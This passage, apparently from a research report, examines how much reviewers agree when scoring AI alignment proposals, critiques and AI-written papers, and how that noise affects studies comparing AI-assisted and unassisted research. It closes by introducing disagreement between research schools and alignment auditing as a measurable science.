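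Even this may be optimistic for alignment, because a study that recruits competent researchers for both arms would have fewer of the weak papers that raise reliability at a large conference. Agreement also depends on what reviewers are asked. In 2014 NeurIPS also asked reviewers whether each paper could have a major impact on part of the field, and the two committees' average answers correlated at only 0.27, about half the figure for overall quality. Some of the drop occurred because the question allowed only two answers. But the value of much alignment research depends on its effect on AI systems that do not exist yet, so reviewers will probably agree less about whether the work is important than about whether it is sound.

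## How far alignment researchers agree when they judge independently

Alignment researchers have directly measured their own agreement in two projects. In one, ten researchers scored research proposals and agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. The other project had a small team rate critiques of conceptual arguments, and its members agreed much more than conference reviewers do.

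### Scores for research proposals

To build TASTE, the benchmark of judgements on AI safety proposals, Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers from MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre. The researchers had six months to four years of experience in the field. They judged 135 proposals written by the language model Claude Opus 4.6, three for each of 45 research problems. Four researchers read each set of three, working alone. They had 90 minutes for five sets, or six minutes per proposal of roughly 280 words.

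Each researcher gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, and separate scores for its research direction and its approach. An overall score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 an idea a research fellow might pitch over lunch, and 5 an idea at the level of an experienced full-time researcher. The instructions were to judge as mentors choosing projects for a four-month fellowship, and to call two proposals roughly equal in the absence of a confident preference. For each set, researchers also reported their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

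Baig and colleagues inferred each researcher's preferences from the overall scores. They split the four readers of each set into two pairs, each of which would later discuss its scores, and checked each researcher's preferences against the two people in the other pair. These two were held-out reviewers, meaning their scores had played no part in the preference being checked. Suppose a researcher gives two proposals 4 and 2. If one held-out reviewer gives them 3 and 2 and the other gives them 2 and 3, agreement on that preference is one half. A held-out reviewer who scores both proposals the same does not count. Each set had three pairs of proposals and four readers, which made 540 possible preferences across all the sets, and 328 remained after ties were excluded.

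Held-out reviewers agreed with 53 per cent of these preferences on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Differences in how harshly reviewers score cannot explain the low agreement, because the same people scored both proposals. If scores are normally distributed, 53 per cent agreement corresponds to a reliability of about 0.1 for a single review.

The sampling error is large. If the 328 checks were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 48 to 59 per cent, and the real interval is probably wider because the same scores enter several comparisons. A reliability of 0.3, like that of conference reviewers, would produce agreement of about 60 per cent. The TASTE researchers' scores were therefore probably noisier than those of conference reviewers, but the difference could be due to sampling error.

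Researchers' confidence in their preferences made little difference to whether held-out reviewers agreed with them at this stage. Held-out reviewers agreed with 59 per cent of strong-confidence preferences, 49 per cent of medium-confidence ones and 56 per cent of weak-confidence ones, but there were only 70 strong-confidence preferences. A large gap between scores didn't predict agreement either. In 111 cases, a researcher scored two proposals for the same problem at least two points apart, and held-out reviewers agreed with the preference about half the time.

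Baig and colleagues also compared proposals for different problems. Often no held-out reviewer had scored both proposals, so the team drew a score for each at random from the held-out reviewers who had read it. Agreement was 49, 51 and 54 per cent for weak, medium and strong confidence. Differences in how severely reviewers score can lower agreement in this comparison.

Individual researchers agreed with their held-out reviewers between 45 and 61 per cent of the time, but each figure rests on only 12 to 53 preferences. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between researchers. The actual standard deviation was about 7, so the range may not reflect real differences in judgement.

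In another round, with proposals of about 500 words, agreement was again around 50 per cent. Baig and colleagues concluded that the reviewers needed more time and a chance to discuss the proposals. They report human agreement of 77 per cent for the finished benchmark, but this figure covers only the pairs that remained after discussion and heavy filtering.

### Ratings of conceptual critiques

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people can agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. The dataset, LMCA, pairs texts that defend a position with critiques of those texts, on topics such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. By August 2026 it contained 1,461 critiques of 560 texts (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

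Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Centrality is how much the position depends on the claims the critique disputes, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. The other five are correctness, clarity, "dead weight" (irrelevant padding), focus on a single issue, and overall quality.

The instructions define many of these numbers exactly. Suppose a text argues that X and Y each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being true, that either would imply Z, and that Z is therefore 75 per cent likely. A critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about one third, because refuting X would lower the probability of Z from 75 to 50 per cent. To get the overall score, the rater multiplies centrality by strength, then adjusts the result for insight, clarity and errors. A rater needs about 5 to 15 minutes for a short text and critique.

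To test agreement, Cooper and colleagues chose 52 critiques of 19 texts at random. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, and nobody saw anyone else's ratings beforehand. They measured the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the gaps on each dimension, with the overall score counting for half. Raters' initial ratings were on average 0.08 to 0.13 away from the average of everyone's final ratings.

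This comparison overstates how closely the raters agree independently, because they arrived at the final ratings after seven to eight hours of meetings and each person's own revised ratings are part of the average. Comparisons between individuals in the wider dataset give larger gaps. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 over 209 critiques, Nguyen's by 0.151 over 103 and Kastner's by 0.159 over 127. Ratings from GPT-5, the best language model they tested in 2025, differed from Cooper's by about 0.21 on the same critiques.

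The published ceiling for LMCA is in different units. The benchmark scores a language model by the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, as Epoch AI explains. Cooper and colleagues estimate from their experts' agreement that even a model with perfect judgement would score only about 0.85, because the experts' ratings are noisy.

The ceiling of 0.85 is the correlation between a perfect judge and the noisy scores. The correlation between two experts' ratings would be lower because both sets would contain noise. A perfect judge's correlation with a noisy score is the square root of the score's reliability, so the ceiling implies a reliability of about 0.72. Some critiques have several ratings, and the average is about 1.5 per critique. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single rating would then have a reliability of about 0.64. At that reliability, two experts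 would prefer the same critique in about 72 per cent of pairs.

Even 0.64 may be too high for independent judgements, because the raters discussed their largest disagreements and sometimes revised their scores.

### Machine learning proposals and AI-written papers

Two studies from 2026 show how far experts agree about similar material in machine learning. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had two experts score 50 research proposals from nine AI systems on qualities such as clarity, soundness and impact. The experts' scores correlated at 0.56, with a margin of error from about 0.33 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues compare this with the disagreement in conference reviewing, but reliability there is considerably lower, at about 0.3. Part of the difference arises because a correlation ignores whether one expert scores more harshly than the other.

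In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 282 volunteer reviews of 140 papers that an AI system had produced without human help. Reviewers chose papers in their own areas and had access to the code and experiment logs. They could give 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 points, but nobody gave more than 6. Among the 95 papers with two or three reviews, 28.4 per cent received identical ratings, and the gap between the highest and lowest ratings averaged 2.00 points.

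An average gap of one step is large given how little of the scale the reviewers used. If they had drawn their ratings at random from all 282, the average gap would have been about 2.35 points, so the actual gap was only 15 per cent smaller. For normally distributed scores, that reduction corresponds to a reliability of about 0.28. The true figure may be nearer 0.2, because many of the 6s went to papers with a single review, and these widen the distribution used for the comparison. Reviewers also reported using language models for about three-quarters of the reviews, mainly to polish or summarise, which could have made their judgements more alike.

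| What experts scored | Published result | Approximate reliability of one review |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety proposals (TASTE) | 53% pairwise agreement | 0.1 |
| AI-written machine learning papers (FARS) | average gap of 2.00 points | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Conference submissions (NeurIPS) | correlations between committee averages | 0.3 |
| Machine learning proposals (IdeaScientist) | correlation of 0.56 | 0.56, ignoring severity |
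| Critiques of arguments (LMCA) | ceiling correlation of 0.85 | 0.64 |

### Why TASTE and LMCA differ so much

To reach a reliability of 0.8 by averaging scores, a study would need about 36 reviews of each work if its reviewers agreed as little as those in TASTE, but only three if they agreed as much as those in LMCA. It would therefore help to know why the LMCA raters agreed more.

One likely cause of this agreement is the wide spread of quality among the critiques, since raters easily agree about pairs that differ greatly. LMCA mixes critiques from many sources. Those written by language models tend to be weak, while the long ones that the team wrote are almost always strong. For one text, three raters gave overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 to a critique that missed the point, and 0.95, 1 and 1 to one that identified the error.

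The TASTE proposals were much more alike than those in Liu and colleagues' study. One language model wrote 80 for each problem, and automated filters selected three that seemed both good and varied. Liu and colleagues' experts scored proposals from nine systems, which may be one reason they agreed more.

However, if reviewers were equally noisy, a narrower spread of quality could lower reliability from 0.64 to 0.1 only if the standard deviation of quality shrank to a quarter of its size. A narrower spread also should not widen the gap between two reviewers' scores for the same item, yet the gap seems larger in TASTE than in LMCA. Most TASTE scores were 2s and 3s, and two unrelated scores from that distribution differ by about one point on average, a quarter of the length of the scale. Because agreement was so close to chance, the real gap must have been nearly as large. In LMCA, the gap between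 two people was about 0.15 of the scale.

That comparison is only suggestive. The LMCA figure includes dimensions such as clarity and dead weight, on which most critiques get similar scores, so the gap in overall scores may be larger than 0.15. Cooper and colleagues also found it harder to settle on an exact strength between about 0.2 and 0.8 than near either end. A pool with many very good and very bad items may therefore have less noise as well as wider differences in quality.

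Time probably explains some of the difference too. TASTE allowed six minutes per proposal, at the low end of the 5 to 15 minutes that raters spent on a short item in LMCA. The LMCA test gives some direct evidence that extra time helps. Before seeing anyone else's scores, Cooper went back over nearly all of her ratings, and their average distance from the final ratings fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult language models' judgements then, but felt that rereading had helped much more. Her first ratings were already fairly close to the final ones, though, so a second look cannot explain most of the difference from TASTE.

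The instructions may matter as well. TASTE's instructions left researchers to decide how much weight to give a project's importance, novelty and chance of success, while LMCA's specify what the overall score should start from. The vagueness of TASTE's scale is a less likely problem. Researchers may have had different ideas of what a fellow would pitch over lunch, and so of what deserves a 3, but that would make some of them harsher than others without changing which of two proposals they preferred.

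Raters in the two projects also judged different things. A rater can assess a critique largely by thinking about the text. To assess a proposal, a researcher must predict what the experiments would find and whether the findings would help make future AI systems safe. The correlation of 0.56 in *IdeaScientist* suggests that experts can agree moderately well about proposals, but judging clarity and soundness requires less prediction than judging a project's value.

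Four of the six LMCA raters also co-wrote the paper, and some of the critiques they rated came from their own team. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version. People who have worked together may read arguments in similar ways, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. But the TASTE researchers came from only two organisations and hardly agreed, so a shared professional background is not enough to produce agreement.

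The data provide some evidence about spread and time, because they include the size of the gaps between raters and the effect of rereading. They cannot separate the effects of the instructions, the question and the choice of raters, because LMCA and TASTE differ in all three. It would help if the TASTE researchers rated a sample of the critiques and the LMCA team scored some of the proposals. If the LMCA team agreed no better about the proposals than the TASTE researchers did, its close working relationship could not be the main explanation for its higher agreement on the critiques.

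### Evidence on finished alignment research

Comparisons of AI-assisted and unassisted work will often involve finished papers, and there is very little evidence on how well alignment researchers agree about them. Baig and colleagues studied short plans from a language model, and warn that their ten researchers may not represent the field. Cooper and colleagues studied critiques, many of which are unrelated to alignment. The FARS collection includes 13 papers on AI safety and alignment, but its agreement figures combine all topics.

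Prize contests and grant rounds could provide better evidence, because several experts often read the same submission. Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, received 135 submissions to a 2023 contest for work that might change its views on AI risk, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The organisers cautioned that other staff members might have chosen different winners. Estimating the reliability of the judging would require each judge's scores, including those for submissions that did not win.

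Agreement could be higher or lower on finished papers than on proposals. A paper reports results, so reviewers don't have to predict whether the experiment will work. But it is also much longer, so one reviewer can more easily miss a flaw that another catches. Plausible reliabilities range from 0.1 to more than 0.6, so a study would have to give at least some of its papers to several reviewers and measure their agreement.

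## How disagreement weakens a measured difference between assisted and unassisted work

Random disagreement between reviewers does not, on average, change the measured gap between AI-assisted and unassisted work. In the invented study, with 20 works in each arm, the AI-assisted works should still score 0.5 points higher on average, even if each work gets a single unreliable review. Reviewers' errors cancel out over many repetitions of the study, as long as they don't favour one arm.

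A single study can still measure a gap far from the true 0.5 points. The standard error of the gap, its typical sampling error, is the square root of 2 × (variance of a work's score) / (works per arm). It is 0.32 points with perfect scoring and 0.50 with one review per work. With one review, 95 per cent of studies would measure a gap between about −0.5 and 1.5 points, and in roughly one in six the AI-assisted work would score lower than the unassisted work.

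Many papers report a standardised difference, a correlation or a win rate instead of the raw gap, and noise does shrink all three.

### Standardised differences and correlations

A standardised difference is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each arm. It lets readers compare results from different rating scales, and its usual forms are Cohen's *d* and Hedges' *g*. Noise leaves the gap alone but increases the standard deviation. Reliability *R* is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the scores, so the standard deviation of the scores is the standard deviation of quality divided by √*R*. Therefore:

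observed standardised difference = true standardised difference × √*R*

In the invented study, quality has a standard deviation of 1, so the true standardised difference is 0.5. With one review per work, the observed standardised difference is 0.5 × √0.4, or 0.32. Averaging two reviews raises reliability to 0.57 and the observed difference to 0.38. The correlation between quality scores and a precisely measured quantity, such as hours of AI use, is also multiplied by √*R*. If both quantities are noisy, the correlation is multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

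This attenuation can distort comparisons between different aspects of quality. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), clinicians rated advice for diabetes patients written by a chatbot and by other clinicians. The reliability of one rating was 0.087 for clinical accuracy and 0.324 for empathy. If the true standardised difference were 0.5 on both, it would appear as 0.15 for accuracy and 0.28 for empathy, and a reader might conclude that the chatbot affected empathy nearly twice as much. For overall quality, averaging three ratings raised reliability from 0.272 to 0.529, so a standardised difference would keep 73 per cent of its true size instead of 52 per cent.

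Dividing the observed difference by √*R* corrects the shrinkage on average, but the result is no more certain because the margin of error grows by the same factor. The correction also requires a usable estimate of reliability. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared research plans from AI agents with and without added skills, and the experts' intraclass correlation for overall quality was negative. Although true reliability cannot be negative, an estimate can be if experts' scores for the same plan differ more than unrelated scores would. The correction can't be applied to a negative estimate because it has no real square root.

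The gap between the two kinds of agent was also smaller than the average disagreement between experts scoring the same plan. The measured gap may therefore be imprecise, but the effect could still be real. In the invented study, the true difference is also smaller than the typical gap between two reviewers, but a large enough sample would still reveal it.

### More reviews or more works

A study's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a true difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For two equal arms, this requires about 15.7 / *d*² works per arm, where *d* is the observed standardised difference. Halving *d* quadruples the number of works required.

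| Reviews per work | Observed standardised difference | Works per arm for 80% power | Total reviews for 80% power | Power with 20 works per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 157 | 314 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 110 | 440 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 95 | 570 | 25% |
| 6 | 0.45 | 79 | 948 | 29% |
| Perfect scoring | 0.50 | 63 | – | 35% |

With 20 works per arm and two reviews of each, the hypothetical study would fail to detect the true difference almost four times out of five. Perfect scoring would raise its power only to 35 per cent, because 20 works are too few to average out the differences in quality between works.

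These figures assume a reliability of 0.4 for one review. With one review per work, a study would need about 210 works per arm at a reliability of 0.3, which is typical of conference reviewing, and about 630 at 0.1, the rough estimate from TASTE's research proposals. Existing trials are much smaller. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 specialists about trials that measure how AI changes people's performance. The trials the specialists discussed had a median of 110 participants. If each participant produced one work and two reviewers scored it, a trial of that size would have about 51 per cent power to detect the invented study's true difference.

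The variance of the measured gap shows whether to spend money on reviews or on works. With *n* works per arm and *k* reviews of each, all from different reviewers, it is:

variance of the gap = (2 / *n*) × (variance of quality + error variance / *k*)

If the total number of reviews is fixed, spreading them over more works always increases power. Eighty reviews give 29 per cent power when 40 works per arm get one review each, 22 per cent when 20 works per arm get two each, and 16 per cent when 10 works per arm get four each. A second review of the same work reduces only the scoring error, whereas a review of a new work also helps average out differences in quality between works.

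But a new piece of research usually costs far more than a review. For a fixed budget, the best number of reviews per work is √[(error variance / quality variance) × (cost of a work / cost of a review)]. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers to carry out research ideas and write up the results. Each project cost about $2,660 before computing costs, based on an average of 103 hours at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and each review cost $50. With the invented study's error variance of 1.5 and quality variance of 1, the best number is about nine reviews per project. Si and colleagues obtained four or five. Under the same assumptions, this would cost only about 7 per cent more than using nine reviews to reach the same precision.

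### When each arm has its own reviewers

So far, we have assumed that reviewers are drawn separately at random for each work. Reviewer severity becomes a much bigger problem if one group scores all the AI-assisted works and another scores all the unassisted ones. This could easily happen if a laboratory compared papers from before and after it adopted an AI tool, using the reviews each paper received at the time.

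Suppose each arm of the invented study has its own panel of three reviewers. The difference between the panels' average severity has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.5 / 3), or about 0.58 points, which is more than the true difference of 0.5. A harsh panel lowers every score in its arm by the same amount, so the problem can't be detected from the spread of scores within the arm. If the arms were equally good, an ordinary significance test would come out significant in about 29 per cent of studies instead of the intended 5 per cent.

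Adding works raises the false alarm rate. With 200 works per arm and the same two panels, it reaches about 70 per cent, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect the difference in severity between the panels, which looks like an effect of AI. The simplest remedy is to have every reviewer score equal numbers of works from both arms, so that differences in severity cancel. A rater model can also estimate each reviewer's severity and subtract it, if enough reviewers have scored works from both arms.

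### Win rates

Some studies give reviewers pairs of works, one AI-assisted and one unassisted, and report how often reviewers prefer the assisted one. Random reviewer errors also move this win rate towards 50 per cent, and the level of agreement between reviewers can be used to estimate by how much.

Suppose a reviewer picks the better work of a pair with probability *p*, and that reviewers' errors are independent. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

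agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

In TASTE, reviewers who judged alone agreed 53 per cent of the time, which gives a *p* of about 0.62. If the AI-assisted work were truly better in 80 per cent of pairs, reviewers would prefer it whenever they judged one of those pairs correctly or one of the others wrongly. Its expected win rate would therefore be 0.80 × 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.38, or only 57 per cent.

| Agreement between reviewers | Chance of picking the better work | A true win rate of 80% appears as | Pairs for 80% power, one judgement each |
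|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 80% | 20 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 73% | 34 |
| 67% | 0.79 | 67% | 62 |
| 61% | 0.73 | 64% | 97 |
| 53% | 0.62 | 57% | about 360 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | no number is enough |

The calculation treats every pair as equally hard to judge. In practice, the pairs that the stronger arm wins tend to be easier to judge, so disagreement shrinks the measured difference a little less. If quality and errors follow normal distributions, a true win rate of 80 per cent would appear as about 60 per cent at TASTE's level of agreement.

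Even without noise, a moderate improvement produces an unimpressive win rate. In the invented study, where the true difference is half a standard deviation, a random AI-assisted work beats a random unassisted one 64 per cent of the time. With one review per work, reviewer disagreement lowers that to 59 per cent.

### Even results that are not evidence of equal quality

The bottom row of the table covers Baig and colleagues' direct comparison of AI and human proposals. The team had built a scaffold, a series of prompts and filters for Claude Opus 4.6. In the round with longer proposals, reviewers preferred the scaffold's proposals about half the time, both when comparing them with paraphrased human proposals and when comparing them with proposals the same model wrote without the scaffold.

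Baig and colleagues saw no clear difference between AI and human proposals and no clear effect from the scaffold, but they attribute both results mostly to noise. Reviewers agreed with each other only about half the time, and at that level of agreement the expected win rate is 50 per cent whether the AI proposals are better in every pair or in none. The researchers also worried that their instructions for matching the proposals' style had favoured the AI side. Dropping the comparisons they suspected made no difference, but with judgements this noisy, even a real bias might not have shown up.

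If the two groups were equal on average and reviewers could judge the proposals, the human proposal would be better in some pairs and the AI proposal in others, and reviewers would tend to agree on which was better in each pair. A 50 per cent win rate is therefore good evidence of similar average quality when agreement is high, but evidence of almost nothing when agreement is at chance level.

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tie. Wang and colleagues compared 60 proposals from a model they had trained with proposals reconstructed from published papers. Three graduate students judged each pair, and a majority vote gave the model 25 wins, 10 ties and 25 losses. Wang and colleagues call the model "competitive" with the human-derived proposals. But all three judges agreed on only 7 to 12 per cent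 of pairs, depending on the question. Judges who picked "A", "B" or "tie" at random with equal probability would all agree on about 11 per cent.

This tie is somewhat more informative than the one in TASTE, because the judges also compared the trained model's proposals with those of the same model before training. In that comparison, they were unanimous on 27 to 32 per cent of pairs and preferred the trained model more often. The judges could evidently see some differences in quality. Any difference between the model's proposals and the human-derived ones was therefore probably harder to see than the effect of training, though either group could still be better.

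Agreement was far higher in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), where two experts agreed on 12 of 15 proposal comparisons about likely impact and 13 of 15 about originality. At 80 per cent agreement, the measured win rate moves less than a quarter of the way towards 50 per cent. With only 15 pairs, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 80 per cent figure runs from about 55 to 93 per cent, so the shrinkage could be mild or severe.

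In a more realistic test in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, chosen from 40, in a selection round for a research fellowship without telling the selectors. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other last, and nobody noticed that a language model had written them. Two proposals are far too few to estimate an average, but the trial shows that an AI-written proposal can reach the middle of a real ranking.

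### Exaggerated results from small studies

Noise makes a true difference harder to detect, and the estimates that do reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate its size. In the invented study with two reviews per work, the standard error is 0.42 points, so only a gap of at least 1.96 × 0.42, or 0.82 points, is significant. Since the true difference is 0.5 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 64 per cent too high. These estimates average about 1.06 points, more than twice the true difference.

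The scores are unbiased, and the average over all such studies would be 0.5. The exaggeration comes from looking only at the 22 per cent that reached significance, as readers do when researchers publish only those. Correcting for attenuation then moves the estimate further from the true value of 0.5. A raw gap of 1.06 corresponds to an observed standardised difference of 0.80, and dividing by √*R* raises it to 1.06.

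At lower reliability, even the direction of the measured difference becomes doubtful. If each of the 40 works got one review with a reliability of 0.1, the study's power would be about 8 per cent. Significant estimates would average nearly five times the true difference, and about one in eleven of them would favour the wrong arm.

### AI and human research ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known comparison of AI and human research ideas, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its AI ideas came from a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the study, 49 natural language processing researchers wrote one idea each, and the model produced ideas on the same topics. Another language model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing their source. They wrote 298 reviews of three sets of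 49 ideas: the human ones, the AI ones, and AI ideas that one author had picked by hand. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to establish the difference in feasibility.

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) later estimated the reliability of the novelty scores, using 98 of the ideas with two to four reviews each. It repeatedly split each idea's reviews into two random groups and correlated the groups' averages. The mean correlation was 0.262, which implies a reliability of 0.415 for the full set of reviews (95 per cent interval 0.113 to 0.605). The observed standardised difference in novelty should therefore be about 64 per cent of the true one, but the interval allows 34 to 78 per cent. An observed difference of 0.3 could correspond to a true one between 0.39 and 0.89.

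Low reliability is no reason to doubt that reviewers found the AI ideas more novel, since random noise makes a significant difference harder to obtain. Whether the ideas would lead to better research is a separate question, which Si and colleagues addressed in the 2025 study. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones. Each researcher wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the results from 1 to 10 without knowing the source of the idea. The overall scores reversed:

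| Average overall score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written ideas | 4.60 | 5.38 | +0.79 |
| As finished projects | 3.97 | 3.41 | −0.56 |

The AI ideas' initial lead was statistically significant, but whether their later deficit was significant depends on what counts as a data point. Si and colleagues found a significant deficit (*p* = 0.01) when they treated all 181 reviews as independent, but not when they averaged the reviews of each project and compared the 43 averages (*p* = 0.175). In the first analysis they also used a one-sided test, which tested only for a deficit and so made significance easier to reach.

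The test on the 43 project averages is the right one for a claim about AI ideas in general. Four reviews of one project all rate the same idea, so they do not show how other AI ideas would score. If a single review has a reliability of 0.3, then 181 reviews spread over 43 projects carry about as much information as 92 reviews of separate projects. Treating the 181 reviews as independent makes the standard error about 1.4 times too small.

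Si and colleagues put more weight on the change in scores. The AI ideas lost 1.35 points more than the human ideas between the two stages, which is the sum of their initial lead of 0.79 and their later deficit of 0.56. This difference was significant even with 43 data points (*p* = 0.004). If the initial lead was partly luck, as is often the case with significant results from small studies, then part of the fall was regression to the mean. But reviewers of the finished projects also noticed weaknesses that reviewers of the written ideas had overlooked, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

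An idea's score before the work began was only weakly related to its score afterwards. Noise would produce a fairly weak correlation even if the ideas' true quality never changed. With a reliability of 0.415 for the first scores and about 0.64 for the second (four reviews at 0.3 each), the expected correlation would be at most about 0.5. Noise alone would not explain the moderately negative correlation that Si and colleagues found for the AI ideas' excitement scores, but 24 ideas are too few to support a firm conclusion.

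### A comparison of assisted and unassisted teams

In those studies the AI worked alone. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing assisted with unassisted work. In that study, 35 student teams wrote one-page research proposals, 18 with AI and 17 without, and revised them a week later. Human reviewers scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.04 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.31 to 0.40.

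Chen and colleagues correctly describe this as no significant advantage, but it is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The standardised interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, so it easily includes a true effect as large as the invented study's. The two kinds of team also worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so the comparison mixes the effect of AI with differences between questions, which ranged from predicting house prices to detecting conflicting claims in biology papers. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association.

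Individual reviewers' scores reportedly correlated at 0.58 with the panel average, but this overstates their agreement because the average includes the reviewer's own score. With three reviewers per proposal, random scores would also correlate with the panel average at 1/√3, or about 0.58. With five reviewers, the same correlation would imply a reliability of about 0.17 for a single review.

The reviewers did detect a benefit from revision, scoring second versions 0.18 points higher than first versions. The interval ran from 0.07 to 0.30, a third as wide as the interval for the effect of AI. Each team's second version was compared with its own first version, so differences between teams and between research questions did not affect the result. A study of AI assistance could gain precision in the same way by having each team do one project with AI and a similar one without it, in random order.

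### A pattern produced by subtraction

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), a human researcher and three language models each wrote a one-page plan for each of eight research projects. Four human reviewers scored all 32 plans on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI plans averaged 3.51 and the human plans 3.52, but with eight projects the true gap could plausibly be half a point or more in either direction.

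For each project, Liu and colleagues subtracted the human plan's score from the average AI score. This difference had a correlation of −0.95 with the human plan's score. They concluded that the AI's advantage came mostly from projects where the human plan was weak, and that the comparison depends heavily on how much effort each human author put in.

The human score appears on both sides of this comparison. If reviewers happen to score a human plan too low, the plan looks weaker and the AI's advantage looks larger. A strong negative correlation is therefore likely even if the AI and human scores have nothing to do with each other. In that case, the expected correlation is:

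−SD(human) / √(SD(human)² + SD(AI)²)

Here SD(human) is the standard deviation of the human scores across the eight projects, which was 0.59. SD(AI) is the same figure for the average AI score. The published results for the three models imply an SD(AI) between 0.27, if their scores varied independently from project to project, and 0.47, if they rose and fell together. The expected correlation is then between −0.91 and −0.78. With only eight projects, a correlation of −0.95 is within chance variation of either value, so it gives very little information about how AI and human plans are related.

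One project's human plan scored 2.4, and without it the human average would rise from 3.52 to 3.68. That plan may have been weak or unlucky with its reviewers. A fairer test would use two reviewers' scores to identify the weak human plans and the other two reviewers' scores to measure the AI's advantage on those projects. Bad luck with the first pair would then not affect the measured advantage.

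Liu and colleagues also had two newer language models score the plans. Both gave the AI plans about 0.9 points more than the human ones, though the human reviewers saw no difference. In Chen and colleagues' study of student teams, GPT-4.1 showed a smaller preference, scoring AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher on average across six ratings, while the human panel's averages were identical. GPT-4.1's scores varied so little that this small gap amounted to a standardised difference of 0.51 and was statistically significant. Replacing human reviewers with a more consistent AI reviewer can therefore turn an inconclusive comparison into a significant one, even when the difference reflects only the AI reviewer's own preference.

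## Telling random noise from disagreement between research schools

The calculations so far assume that one reviewer's residual noise is unrelated to another's. This is reasonable when the noise comes from a reviewer misreading a paragraph or having a bad day, but not when a group of reviewers all believe, for example, that experiments on today's models reveal little about future ones. Each additional reviewer from that group will mark down the same papers for the same reason.

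A research school is a group whose members share views on which problems matter and what counts as progress, so they tend to give similar scores. School disagreement is any difference in scores that recurs because reviewers belong to different schools.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise*, by Sibony and Sunstein, summarises the book of the same name that they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In one study of criminal sentencing they cite, the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. They divide such differences into three kinds. Level noise occurs because some judges are tougher than others on every case. Occasion noise occurs because the same judge decides differently when tired or in a hurry. Pattern noise occurs because judges rank the cases differently, as when a generally lenient judge is hard on repeat offenders. Sibony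 and Sunstein think pattern noise is often the largest of the three, and they trace it to people's values, preferences and tastes.

*Precision in the Face of Noise* gives the book's formula, which counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise squared is the variance of severity in the invented study (0.5), and pattern noise squared is the residual variance (1). School disagreement is the portion of pattern noise that members of a school have in common. To identify it, one can ask what would happen to an unusual score if somebody judged the work again:

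| Source of the unusual score | Same reviewer scores again | Another member of the same school scores | Member of another school scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing accident | changes | changes | changes |
| Personal preference | stays | changes | changes |
| View shared by a school | stays | stays | changes |
| Error shared by the whole field | stays | stays | stays |

A reviewer's personal preference is stable, but it still behaves like noise in a study with many reviewers because their different preferences offset each other. A view shared by a research school does not average out unless the panel includes reviewers from other schools.

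It is debatable whether disagreement between research schools counts as noise. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that noise is unwanted variability and that the idea applies mainly to organisations that want to judge "with one voice". An insurance company wants its underwriters to be interchangeable, but nobody wants all film reviewers to agree.

### Divisions within alignment research

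Alignment researchers argue openly about what good work looks like. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) complains that the field can't tell whether its work is succeeding, whereas people who design model architectures or training algorithms have numbers everyone in their area tries to improve. Marks proposes such a number for alignment auditing, the search for hidden flaws in a model. Researchers would build test models with known flaws, then judge an auditing tool by how often AI agents equipped with it find those flaws.

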